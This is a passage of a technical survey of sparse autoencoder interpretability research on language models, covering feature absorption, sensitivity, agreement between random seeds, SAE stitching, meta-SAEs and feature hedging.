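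For comparing one SAE with another, a constant bias would matter less. The main comparison used SAEs with 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

- ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had the most absorption of the seven types. One possible reason is that L1 rewards even partial absorption, which this metric counts.
- Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, had the least. Karvonen and colleagues put the advantage of such hierarchical designs at 30–40% on the metrics where it was clearest, absorption among them. At an L0 above 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others across the benchmark.
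- SAEs with p-annealing, which gradually changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training, consistently had less absorption than Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. The Gated SAEs nevertheless preserved the language model's predictions better.

Within each type of SAE, absorption was lower at higher L0. It increased with width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents in all seven types, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. All the SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens, so the wider ones may have been further from convergence, which could account for some of the increase.

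Absorption also increased with width in Gemma Scope SAEs of up to a million latents, on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The layers tested included layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, where the original metric cannot be applied.

Over the same range of widths, wider SAEs did better on two popular measures of quality. They preserved the language model's predictions better and scored higher on automated interpretability. In that test, one language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict where the latent fires. Most of the test texts either activate the latent strongly or come from a random sample. Few are likely to be texts where the latent should fire but doesn't, so a latent with such failures can still get an excellent score.

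### Beyond spelling

Nearly all of this evidence concerns 26 features, one for each first letter. Spelling is convenient to test but an odd basis for generalising, because a first letter has thousands of children and almost nothing to do with what they mean. A feature such as "mammal" has fewer children, and they resemble one another. Small models may also represent spelling poorly. *SAEBench* found substantially different absorption patterns in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's weaker grasp of the concepts being tested.

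The test is still standard. *Tree SAE* (2026) measures absorption and splitting with first letters and the 0.03 threshold, and also requires a latent to reach an F1 of 0.4 before it counts as representing a letter.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) provide the broadest evidence on other concepts. They define sensitivity as the probability that a latent fires on texts similar to the ones that activate it. Their method doesn't need a list of concepts or a description of the latent. For each latent, they collect 15 short passages that activate it and ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new ones with the same property. The sensitivity score is the fraction of the new passages on which the latent fires.

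They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Interpretability and sensitivity were weakly correlated, at 0.24.

Some passages may have failed to activate a latent because the language model imitated its real examples poorly. To check this, the researchers showed human judges 62 failed passages, mixed with real activating passages and passages written for other latents, without telling them which was which. The judges rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. They called only one of the 62 unrelated.

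Sensitivity, like absorption, was worse in wider SAEs and, at a given width, in those with fewer active latents (lower L0). Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Both trends remained after the researchers controlled for how often each latent fires. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven SAE types from SAEBench, which they tested on both Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M.

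Tian and colleagues describe absorption as one cause of poor sensitivity. Their test detects when a latent fails to activate but does not check whether a more specific latent activated instead, so it cannot measure how much of the decline is due to absorption. Results from Matryoshka SAEs are some evidence that absorption does not explain the whole decline. These SAEs' first-letter absorption barely increased with width, yet their sensitivity fell like that of the other types. Either something else also makes latents in wide dictionaries unreliable, or these SAEs absorb other concepts more than they absorb letters.

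The sensitivity test excludes latents that fire too rarely to supply 15 examples in two million tokens, and those that often stop firing when the passage is shortened. These exclusions removed 51% of latents at the smallest Gemma Scope width and 79% at the largest, so the comparison across widths covers mainly common latents with simple triggers. Ten passages are also too few to reveal small gaps, so the test would probably miss a single exception like "short". A latent that misses a random 5% of its inputs would still fire on all ten passages about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

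Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured absorption for families of related concepts in GPT-2. They compared standard SAEs with a design in which a group of latents shares a small subspace. The standard SAEs had more absorption, although they reconstructed the activations more accurately.

Dalili and Mahdavi's work also raises a problem for both absorption metrics, which treat the parent feature as a single direction. In the language model Mistral-7B, the months of the year form a ring in calendar order, and moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. They identified 77 latents in a standard SAE that respond to month names. A probe with one direction can separate months from other words but cannot describe a position on the ring, so it captures only part of what those latents should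 represent.

*HiPACE*, by Zhang and colleagues, studies families such as "fruit" with the children "apple", "banana" and "pear", but it uses the word "absorption" differently. There, absorption means that the dictionary keeps a shared direction for the family and loses what distinguishes its members. For $k$ active children, each differing from the shared direction by an amount $\alpha$, the predicted switch comes at a sparsity weight of

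$$\lambda_c=\frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

Using one latent instead of $k$ saves $k-1$ units of sparsity penalty but adds a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2$ for each of the $k$ children. The sparsity weight at which merging becomes favorable is therefore $2\alpha^2$ for two children and $1.5\alpha^2$ for three, and it keeps falling as families get larger. Here the specific directions disappear and the general one remains, whereas in the first-letter experiments the general latent stops firing and the specific one remains. A low score on one kind of absorption therefore doesn't imply a low score on the other.

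## Different random seeds give different latents

Absorption makes individual latents unreliable, but separate training runs could still produce the same errors and end with the same dictionary. Researchers can test for this agreement by training again with a different seed, the number that determines an SAE's random starting weights. In 2024, the evidence on agreement between runs looked reassuring.

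*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 small with different seeds. For each latent, they looked for the most similar decoder direction in an SAE of the same type with a different seed. SAEs trained in the usual way, to reconstruct activations, had similar latents under both seeds. But the latents of a variant trained only to preserve the language model's predictions differed a lot between seeds. Braun and colleagues took this as a sign that many sets of latents can produce the same output.

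In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that only 42% of latents were shared between seeds in their main experiment. They summarise the earlier results on GPT-2, from Braun and colleagues and from Leask and colleagues, as more than 90% shared.

The experiment used TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Two SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Their latents should have matched more easily than those compared in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where the language models also came from different seeds.

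### Matching two dictionaries

The latents of an SAE have no natural order. Shuffling the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder in the same way produces an SAE that computes the same function. There is therefore no reason to expect latent 17 in one SAE to correspond to latent 17 in another, and we have to match the latents before we can compare the two SAEs fairly.

Paulo and Belrose give every latent in one SAE a different partner in the other, choosing the pairs that maximise the total cosine similarity. For decoder directions $d_i$ and $d'_j$, this means finding the reordering $\pi$ that maximises

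$$\sum_i \cos\left(d_i,\,d'_{\pi(i)}\right).$$

The table compares two invented SAEs with three latents each. Each cell gives the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, then that of the two encoder directions.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.85 / 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.25 / 0.20 |

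B1 is the nearest decoder to both A1 and A2, but only one of them can be matched with it. Matching B1 with A1, the closest pair, leaves A2 with a poor match, and the total is then at most 0.90 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 1.35. Matching A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.25 = 1.90, the highest of the six possible totals.

With 32,768 latents, the number of possible matchings has more than 130,000 digits, so nobody can check them all. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without doing so. It treats one minus the cosine as a cost and relies on a simple fact: subtracting a constant from a whole row or column changes the total cost of every matching by the same amount, so the best matching stays the best. In the example, the algorithm subtracts the smallest cost in each row, then the smallest in each column:

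$$\begin{pmatrix}0.10&0.20&0.90\\0.15&0.80&0.85\\0.90&0.85&0.75\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0.10&0.80\\0&0.65&0.70\\0.15&0.10&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0.80\\0&0.55&0.70\\0.15&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

No entry is negative, so a matching made entirely of zeros must have the smallest total. The only such matching here pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3. Larger problems usually need further rounds of adjustment before such a matching appears, and the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of latents. According to a blog post from EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, matching two SAEs with 131,000 latents took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory.

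Paulo and Belrose run the algorithm twice, once on the decoders and once on the encoders. A latent is shared if both runs give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. Otherwise it is an orphan. (The final version, published at ICLR in 2026, replaces "orphan" with "unpaired".) In the example, the encoders give the same three pairs as the decoders, but only A1 is shared. A2 is an orphan because its encoder similarity is 0.60, and A3 is an orphan because both its similarities are below 0.7.

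The threshold of 0.7 is a judgement, but it isn't arbitrary, because it excludes more than 99% of the latents for which the encoder and decoder matchings disagree. Later papers, including *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), use the same rule.

The choice of matching algorithm made little difference in two studies that checked it. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share when they matched each latent to its nearest neighbour, even if another latent was already matched to it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) made the same check and found that the two sets of matched latents overlapped by about 98%. The older studies' use of nearest neighbours therefore doesn't explain why they found so much more agreement.

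### How much two runs have in common

The matched pairs from the two Pythia SAEs fall into two clusters, one with high similarity and one with low. The average cosine similarity is 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agree on a partner, and 0.33 where they disagree. By a rough calculation, random directions in Pythia's 768-dimensional activation space would reach only about 0.15 after the best matching, so 0.33 is above chance, but it is far too low to treat the two latents as the same.

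The 42% figure is approximate. The EleutherAI post gave 53% for what appears to be the same set-up, and the 2025 paper does not explain the change. The threshold also matters, since the latents with an agreed partner average 0.72, so many of them fall just below 0.7. Under a looser rule, which requires only that the two matchings agree on the partner, more than 30% of latents in SAEs with 131,000 latents still had no counterpart.

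Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the same data, for a total of nine seeds, and compared all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of being shared with each other SAE, only about 1% would have no counterpart (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Some latents are therefore much more reproducible than others. The share found in only one SAE fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. This suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many SAEs one trained, although nine seeds are few to extrapolate from.

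This is discouraging for anyone seeking a complete list of features. In each of the nine SAEs, 35% of the latents appear in none of the others. That makes roughly 100,000 such latents in total, three times the width of any one SAE.

The latents that fire most often tend to have a counterpart in all eight other SAEs, and those that fire least often tend to have none. But a significant number of orphans fire more often than some latents that have a counterpart in all eight.

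Agreement was lowest in Llama 3 8B, the largest model in the study, where two SAEs with 131,000 latents on the same MLP layer shared only 30% of them. These SAEs also had four times as many latents as the ones on Pythia, so the result does not show that larger language models are harder to decompose consistently.

### Which training choices matter

SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds share a smaller fraction of their latents as the number of latents increases, with other settings unchanged. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a large enough dictionary would return the network's true features, in which case larger SAEs should agree more.

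Raising *k*, the number of latents that may fire at once, also reduces the overlap, while longer training increases it. Overlap is nearly constant across Pythia's middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. The SAE's position within a layer has no consistent effect. In GPT-2 and another small model, SmolLM, SAEs trained on MLP outputs overlapped more across seeds than those trained on the residual stream, but in Pythia they didn't.

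The type of SAE explains at least part of the conflict with the earlier results. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents between seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Braun and colleagues had used ReLU with L1, which most researchers have since abandoned for designs that reconstruct better at the same L0. Paulo and Belrose also point out that the older SAEs had fewer latents than theirs. This explanation is less convincing for Braun and colleagues' SAEs, which started with 46,080 latents, although only about 26,000 were still in use in the one they analysed most closely.

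### Orphans with good explanations

To test whether orphans are noise that a researcher can discard, Paulo and Belrose automatically scored how interpretable the latents are. Llama 3.1 70B explained each latent from 40 examples, then used the explanation to predict which of 200 other passages activate it. Half of them do, so guessing gives a score of 0.5.

The latents' explanations scored 0.72 on average. Latents found with more seeds tended to have higher scores, and most latents with a poor match had low or middling scores, but a significant fraction of the latents found in only one SAE had good explanations. For example, one latent in the first SAE fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the second SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, fires on characters inside longer words, often in languages other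 than English, and its explanation scored 0.56. In another pair, with a similarity of 0.97, both latents fire on adverbs of frequency such as "often".

Paulo and Belrose infer that any single run probably misses some interpretable features. They chose the clearest examples they could find, which were poorly matched pairs with a high score in one SAE and a low score in the other. The lack of a match also does not prove that the second SAE fails to represent the concept. Several of its latents may represent the concept together, which one-to-one matching cannot detect. In either case, a researcher who looked for a country-abbreviation latent in the second SAE might not find one.

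### Why the runs disagree

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss having many local minima, since training from different starting points can end in different ones. They would have expected the minima to share more latents. The number of minima explains little by itself, because each reordering of the same latents is a separate minimum. There would be many minima even if every run found the same dictionary.

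Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, give conditions that guarantee agreement between runs as the amount of data grows. The runs must have the same objective and enough data to estimate it well, training must come close to the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same latents, apart from their order. Their theorem compares runs on different amounts of data, but the conditions also apply to different seeds. Paulo and Belrose gave all their SAEs the same objective and the same 8 billion tokens, so the likely causes of disagreement are training that stops short of the best solution and a loss with several equally good solutions. Paulo and Belrose's experiments do not separate the two. Some researchers have since argued that better training can make SAEs highly consistent, as measured by PW-MCC, the average similarity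 of the matched decoders.

Absorption could also cause seed dependence. The EleutherAI post suggested that if several patterns of absorption give similar losses, training might reach a different one with each seed. The later paper questioned whether this was the main cause, because absorption and seed dependence respond differently to the same changes.

| Change | Latents shared between seeds | Absorption |
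|---|---|---|
| More latents | Fewer | More |
| Higher *k* | Fewer | Less |
| Longer training | More | More |

More absorption goes with fewer shared latents only in the first row. If absorption caused most of the disagreement between seeds, this pattern should appear in every row.

This argument has weaknesses. Paulo and Belrose took the absorption column from published results on other SAEs, mostly on the residual stream. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, but acknowledge that the standard metric may not work on MLP outputs. The row for longer training is also uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues found no steady trend in absorption with the amount of training data, although SAEs that saw less data often had less of it. Each change also affects more than absorption. For example, a higher *k* lets an SAE use latents for weaker parts of the activation, and if those latents vary with the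 seed, they could hide a smaller contribution from absorption.

The geometry of absorption gives a better reason for doubt. In the simple mechanism, absorption changes the parent's encoder and the child's decoder, but not the parent's decoder or the child's encoder. Suppose one SAE's "starts with S" latent has an exception for "short" and another's has an exception for "snake". Their encoders, $p-c_1$ and $p-c_2$, have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which would make both latents orphans, but their decoders are both $p$. If such differences were common, many orphans would have one similarity near 1 and the other much lower. Paulo and Belrose instead found that encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated, and that both were usually low when the two matchings disagreed. Most orphans therefore look like different latents rather than the same latent with different exceptions.

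### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

Because the starting weights matter, some results that seemed to show agreement between SAEs are in doubt. In 2024, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between Gemma Scope SAEs on adjacent layers of Gemma 2, with good results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later told Paulo and Belrose privately that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed.

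Adjacent layers have similar activations because each layer only adds to the residual stream. If two SAEs on such layers also start with the same directions, a given latent can develop similarly in both. Matches between their latents may still reflect features that persist from one layer to the next, but part of the agreement probably comes from the shared starting point. Retraining the SAEs with a different seed for each layer would show how large that part is. The absorption rates measured on Gemma Scope are not affected, because each rate concerns a single SAE.

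The same problem may affect the work of Ghosh and colleagues, who compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. In two of their three examples of matched latents from SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the latent has the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). This would be very unlikely if the SAEs' thousands of latents were in random order, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights. If so, the agreement they report is probably higher than it would be between different seeds.

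Agreement with the reference SAE was low when training data was scarce. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its latents with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 29%. For ReLU SAEs, the share rose from 28% to 47% over the same range. Reconstruction came close to the reference's long before the latents did, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has settled on a stable dictionary.

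Their examples also support a strict similarity threshold. Even in the BatchTopK SAE with the least data, the encoder and decoder matchings gave 67% of latents the same partner, but latents paired this way can have different meanings. In one ReLU pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the first latent responded to medical topics and the second to mathematical expressions and code.

### Tests outside language models

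Two latents with similar weights can still affect the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) examined this in DINOv2, a vision model, by removing each latent of a matched pair separately and comparing the effects on the output. The share of pairs with similar effects rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share alongside the share of pairs with high decoder similarity.

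Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, found even less agreement in physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve a differential equation by minimising how much their output violates it. They trained three networks on each of six problems and three SAEs on each network. After Hungarian matching, the average cosine similarity between decoders was 0.353, and only 1.5% of latents exceeded 0.7. These were ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the type that had seemed stable on GPT-2, so this design does not guarantee stability.

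The setting is very different from a language model, however. The SAEs had 512 latents on 128-dimensional activations, and about a fifth of the latents fired on each input. The training data was 16,000 points on a grid of positions and times. By a rough calculation, random directions in 128 dimensions would have an average similarity of about 0.25 after the best matching, so these dictionaries have little in common.

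Patil and colleagues argue that the latents vary but their effects are stable. Removing a latent that tracks a physical quantity tends to change the network's output in a limited region, and they say the size of that region varies little. But their evidence comes from networks trained with different seeds, not from different SAEs of the same network, so it does not show that a second SAE would yield a latent with the same effect.

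## Larger and smaller dictionaries divide concepts differently

A researcher who trains an SAE must choose its width as well as its seed, and the method doesn't determine which width is right. If SAEs found canonical features, the choice would hardly matter once the dictionary was large enough. A wider SAE would keep the features a narrower one had found and add missing ones until none remained. Leask et al. (ICLR 2025) introduced SAE stitching to test whether a dictionary is complete and meta-SAEs to test whether its latents are atomic.

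### SAE stitching

A latent from one SAE can be added to another SAE trained on the same activations, because an SAE's output is a sum of its latents' contributions. Leask and colleagues did this with eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths that double from 768 to 98,304, and with two Gemma Scope SAEs. They followed five steps for each pair of neighbouring sizes.

1. For every latent in the larger SAE, find the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller SAE.
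2. Add that latent alone to the smaller SAE and record the change in reconstruction error.
3. Choose a similarity threshold that roughly separates the latents that lower the error from those that raise it. Latents below the threshold are called novel latents, and those above it reconstruction latents.
4. Add all the novel latents to the smaller SAE.
5. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller SAE that it resembles more closely than the threshold. Then, for each linked group, remove the smaller SAE's latents and put in the larger SAE's.

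The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), the blog post in which Bussmann and Leask first described the method, says they chose it "somewhat arbitrarily" from a plot, and notes that it is close to $1/\sqrt2$. A short calculation shows why the effect might change sign there. Let $r$ be the part of the activation that the smaller SAE fails to reconstruct. Adding a latent with activation $f$ and unit decoder direction $d$ changes the squared error by

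$$\lVert r-fd\rVert^2-\lVert r\rVert^2=f^2-2f\,(d\cdot r).$$

Suppose the activation is just $fd$, and the smaller SAE reconstructs it as well as it can with one latent, whose direction has cosine similarity $s$ with $d$. Then $d\cdot r=f(1-s^2)$, and the change is $f^2(2s^2-1)$. This is negative when $s$ is below $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, and positive above it, because adding a latent too similar to an existing one makes the SAE reconstruct the same part of the activation twice.

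For Gemma Scope, the best threshold was only 0.4, possibly because several latents in the smaller SAE each capture part of $d$. Three perpendicular latents that each have a similarity of 0.4 with $d$ together cover 48% of its squared length, which is almost the break-even point.

### What the larger dictionary adds

In the smallest pair, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE (43%) were novel. The blog post gives a general figure of 35%, and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports that "only one-third" are novel when the width doubles. The highest share one could expect is about half, since the larger SAE also needs latents for what the smaller one already represents. If each of the 768 original latents kept one counterpart, 657 of the 768 added latents represented new information.

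One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure". The three most similar latents in the smaller SAE have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smaller SAE's average error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller SAE has a higher error in general, and the gap is wider on this phrase.

Adding all 657 novel latents lowered the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, roughly half of the 18% reduction seen in the larger SAE. This is evidence that small SAEs are incomplete, because if they represented every feature, only coarsely, no latent could have been added without removing another.

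Some latents might look novel only because they come from another training run. The paper also compares SAEs of the same size. At the same threshold, 94% of latents had a close match in another SAE of equal width, so chance differences between runs explain only a small part of the 43%. This result is for the GPT-2 SAEs, which used an L1 penalty. In the TopK SAEs that agree much less across seeds, many latents would count as novel even without a change in width.

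The cosine rule can also misclassify a combination of existing features as novel. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular, a "blue square" direction has a similarity of 0.71 with each, right at the threshold. A direction made equally of three perpendicular parts has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even though the smaller SAE contains all three parts. However, most latents below the threshold lowered the error when added, so such combinations cannot explain the majority of them.

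The smallest SAE is expected to be incomplete because it has only as many latents as GPT-2's residual stream has dimensions. The larger SAEs provide stronger evidence of incompleteness. The last doubling in size still reduced reconstruction error, from 1.21 to 1.14, but by much less than the first. These experiments do not show whether a much larger SAE would be complete.

The blog post also combined novel latents from seven SAEs into a "Frankenstein" SAE. With about 40,000 latents and a retrained decoder, it reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. The post notes that the comparison is not quite fair, because the combined SAEs use many more latents per input. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for a slightly wider ordinary SAE.

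### What happens to concepts the small SAE already has

Swapping in the reconstruction latents nearly always lowered L0, but most individual swaps slightly increased the error. The larger SAE mainly re-encodes these parts of the activation with fewer active latents.

Often this is the familiar feature splitting. In a reply to a comment on the blog post, one author gave the example of weekdays. The 768-latent SAE has a single latent for weekdays, while the 49,152-latent SAE has separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The single latent's direction is close to the average of the separate latents' directions.

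Weekdays also illustrate how wider SAEs might keep splitting a concept indefinitely. Their activations in GPT-2 form a cycle, as do those for months in Mistral-7B. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle. Each latent covered an arc, and SAEs with more latents had shorter arcs and reconstructed the points better. There is no correct number of arcs, and an SAE could keep dividing a curve like this while rarer features still have no latent.

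Splitting does not explain other groups of latents. Some latents in the larger SAE were similar to several latents in the smaller one, as if the larger SAE had combined them. This led Leask and colleagues to ask whether latents in wide SAEs are made of simpler parts.

### Meta-SAEs

A meta-SAE is an SAE whose training data is the decoder of another SAE. It never processes text or activations. Each decoder direction $d_i$ is one training example, and the meta-SAE tries to rebuild it from a few directions $m_j$ of its own, called meta-latents:

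$$d_i\approx b+\sum_j g_j(d_i)\,m_j.$$

In the main experiment, a BatchTopK meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents decomposed the decoder directions of the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, using an average of four active meta-latents per direction. The training set was small by the usual standards, so the researchers went through it 2,000 times.

The best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. Its meta-latents correspond to scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposes into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. The meta-latents for the Android operating system include mobile phones, operating systems and, less expectedly, Californian cities.

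The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. To test whether the decompositions made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The four wrong options described random latents, so a broad hint such as "science" would often have been enough.

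The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the most similar ones from an ordinary SAE of about that size and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. The smaller SAE was trained on GPT-2's activations, without access to the larger SAE's decoder. Because both methods found similar directions, the meta-latents are unlikely to be an artifact of the meta-SAE. The similarity also suggests that many latents in a wide dictionary are combinations of latents in a narrower one, and so are not atomic.

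### Composition and absorption

Leask and colleagues attribute these combinations to feature composition, in which an SAE uses one latent for several features that occur together. A "red triangle" latent, like the earlier "blue square", lets the SAE use one active latent instead of two, even though colour and shape are independent. Absorption also reduces the number of active latents, but it requires a hierarchy among the features. After absorption, the general latent remains, with exceptions, whereas full composition leaves no latent for "red".

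The number of spare latents that composition needs grows quickly with the number of features. Representing a hundred colours and a hundred shapes separately takes 200 latents, while representing every combination of them takes 10,000. The four-latent toy model of Chanin and colleagues had no spare latents for combinations, so its clean recovery of independent features isn't evidence against composition.

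Even with unlimited width, composition doesn't always reduce the number of active latents. An author's reply to comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post about the limits of studying one layer at a time, describes a case where it increases the number. Suppose $k$ colours and $k$ shapes are present at once, and each combined latent fires whenever its colour and its shape are both present. The combined dictionary then activates $k^2$ latents, while a dictionary with separate colour and shape latents activates $2k$. Combining therefore activates fewer latents when $k=1$ (1 against 2), the same number when $k=2$, and more when $k=3$ (9 against 6).

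Toy models provide only weak direct evidence for composition. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the two-dimensional hidden layer of a toy network. Every input in their main experiments contained one of two "x" features and one of two "y" features, and the SAEs mostly learned the four pairs. Commenters objected that nothing in the SAE's training indicated which directions the researchers regarded as the true ones. In the first dataset, the x and y features in an input always had equal strength, so only the pairs varied. Anders agreed that the SAE was not really learning composed features in that case, and doubted that this kind of dataset was the best way to study the question.

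The "Einstein" latent is also an odd example of composition, because Einstein is always a scientist, always famous, and his name always starts with E. These features are parents of "Einstein", not independent features like colour and shape. Absorption would produce this kind of decoder, since it adds the general directions to the specific one. The meta-latent for a capital E looks like the same effect as in the first-letter experiments, but found by decomposing the specific latent's decoder.

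### Does a decomposition rule out an atomic concept?

Suppose GPT-2 does have an atomic feature for Einstein, with its own direction $c$, and the latent's decoder direction is $c$ plus the directions for "scientist", "German" and the rest. A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 decoder directions would learn the parts that many of those directions share, such as "German", and leave $c$ in its error because $c$ helps to reconstruct only one. The 45% of the variance that remained unexplained could include many such directions, but it could also be noise or parts that the meta-SAE failed to find.

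The result also depends on the size of the meta-dictionary. A meta-SAE with 49,152 meta-latents could copy every decoder direction and activate one meta-latent for each, which would make every latent look atomic. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, points out that a meta-dictionary must therefore be too small to memorise individual directions. But a small meta-dictionary has to use shared structure, so finding such structure does not by itself prove that the individual concepts are missing.

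Separate features can share structure without being combined. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of text. Each word is a separate feature, so the true features are known. The network still gave related words similar directions. For example, the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, and because the words tend to occur together, each helps to reconstruct the other. Words formed clusters by meaning when the compression was strong or when training penalised large weights.

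A meta-SAE trained on these directions would presumably find meta-latents for the clusters and decompose "Christmas" into something like "winter" and "religion", though Prieto and colleagues did not train one. The decomposition would describe the geometry accurately, but "Christmas" would still be one of the network's features, so even a latent that matched this feature perfectly would fail the test for atomicity.

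Levinson trained SAEs with a penalty on latents that a meta-SAE could easily reconstruct. The strongest penalty made latents fire together slightly more often, the opposite of what he wanted, and increased reconstruction error by 13–20%. He suggests that this penalty separated directions whose shared geometry reflected real structure in the data. He also acknowledges that representing "Einstein" may be a good use of a latent.

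A meta-SAE examines a dictionary, so it cannot establish which units the language model uses. The reply on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes the same point about ordinary SAEs. It may be possible to describe one layer's activations either as "red square" or as "red" plus "square", and the model need not use the sparser description. One commenter thought the distinction didn't matter, because the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later layers together contain the effect of "red". Another proposed changing a feature and observing the output. A reply defending the post said this can show whether a direction affects the output, but not whether it is exactly the model's own feature.

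A useful experiment would compare the "Einstein" latent with the sum of its meta-latents. Some of these meta-latents also fit the immunologist Paul Ehrlich, another famous German scientist with a name starting with E. If later layers retrieved facts about Einstein only when the part of the latent's direction not explained by the meta-latents was present, that part would be a good candidate for an atomic concept.

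### Choosing a width for the task

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features. Their argument is strongest against the plan to find such a dictionary by making standard SAEs larger, because widening an SAE adds missing information and more specific latents at the same time. The experiments covered only two language models, and none of the SAEs had millions of latents.

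They advise trying several widths and using the one that works best for the task. Their own tests found no single best width. They trained probes that could use only one latent on eight datasets, including one on the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and the best width depended on the dataset. In another test, they removed the latents most relevant to one concept and checked whether probes for other concepts still worked. Wider SAEs tended to do worse on this test, though not every increase in width lowered the score.

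A commenter on the stitching post suggested that the most useful dictionary might combine latents from several sizes, because at any one width some features are already split too finely while others are too rare to have appeared. Bussmann and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the original advice to choose a size, later objected that training and evaluating a range of SAEs is expensive. They proposed the nested Matryoshka design to keep general and specific latents together in one SAE.

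## Feature hedging in autoencoders that are too narrow

In May 2025, David Chanin, Tomáš Dulka and Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE is too narrow to represent every feature, the missing features also distort the latents it does have. They called this feature hedging. If one feature has a latent and a correlated feature has none, the latent takes on part of the missing feature's direction. It then reconstructs both features imperfectly instead of one perfectly.

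The conditions for hedging probably hold in every SAE trained on a language model. Even very wide SAEs seem to miss some features, and few features of language are independent of all the others.

### One latent and two features

The simplest toy model in the paper has two features and an SAE with a single latent. The features' directions are at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The latent mainly learns the feature with direction $t$, which is present on 25% of inputs. The researchers varied how often the other feature, with direction $u$, appears with and without the $t$ feature.

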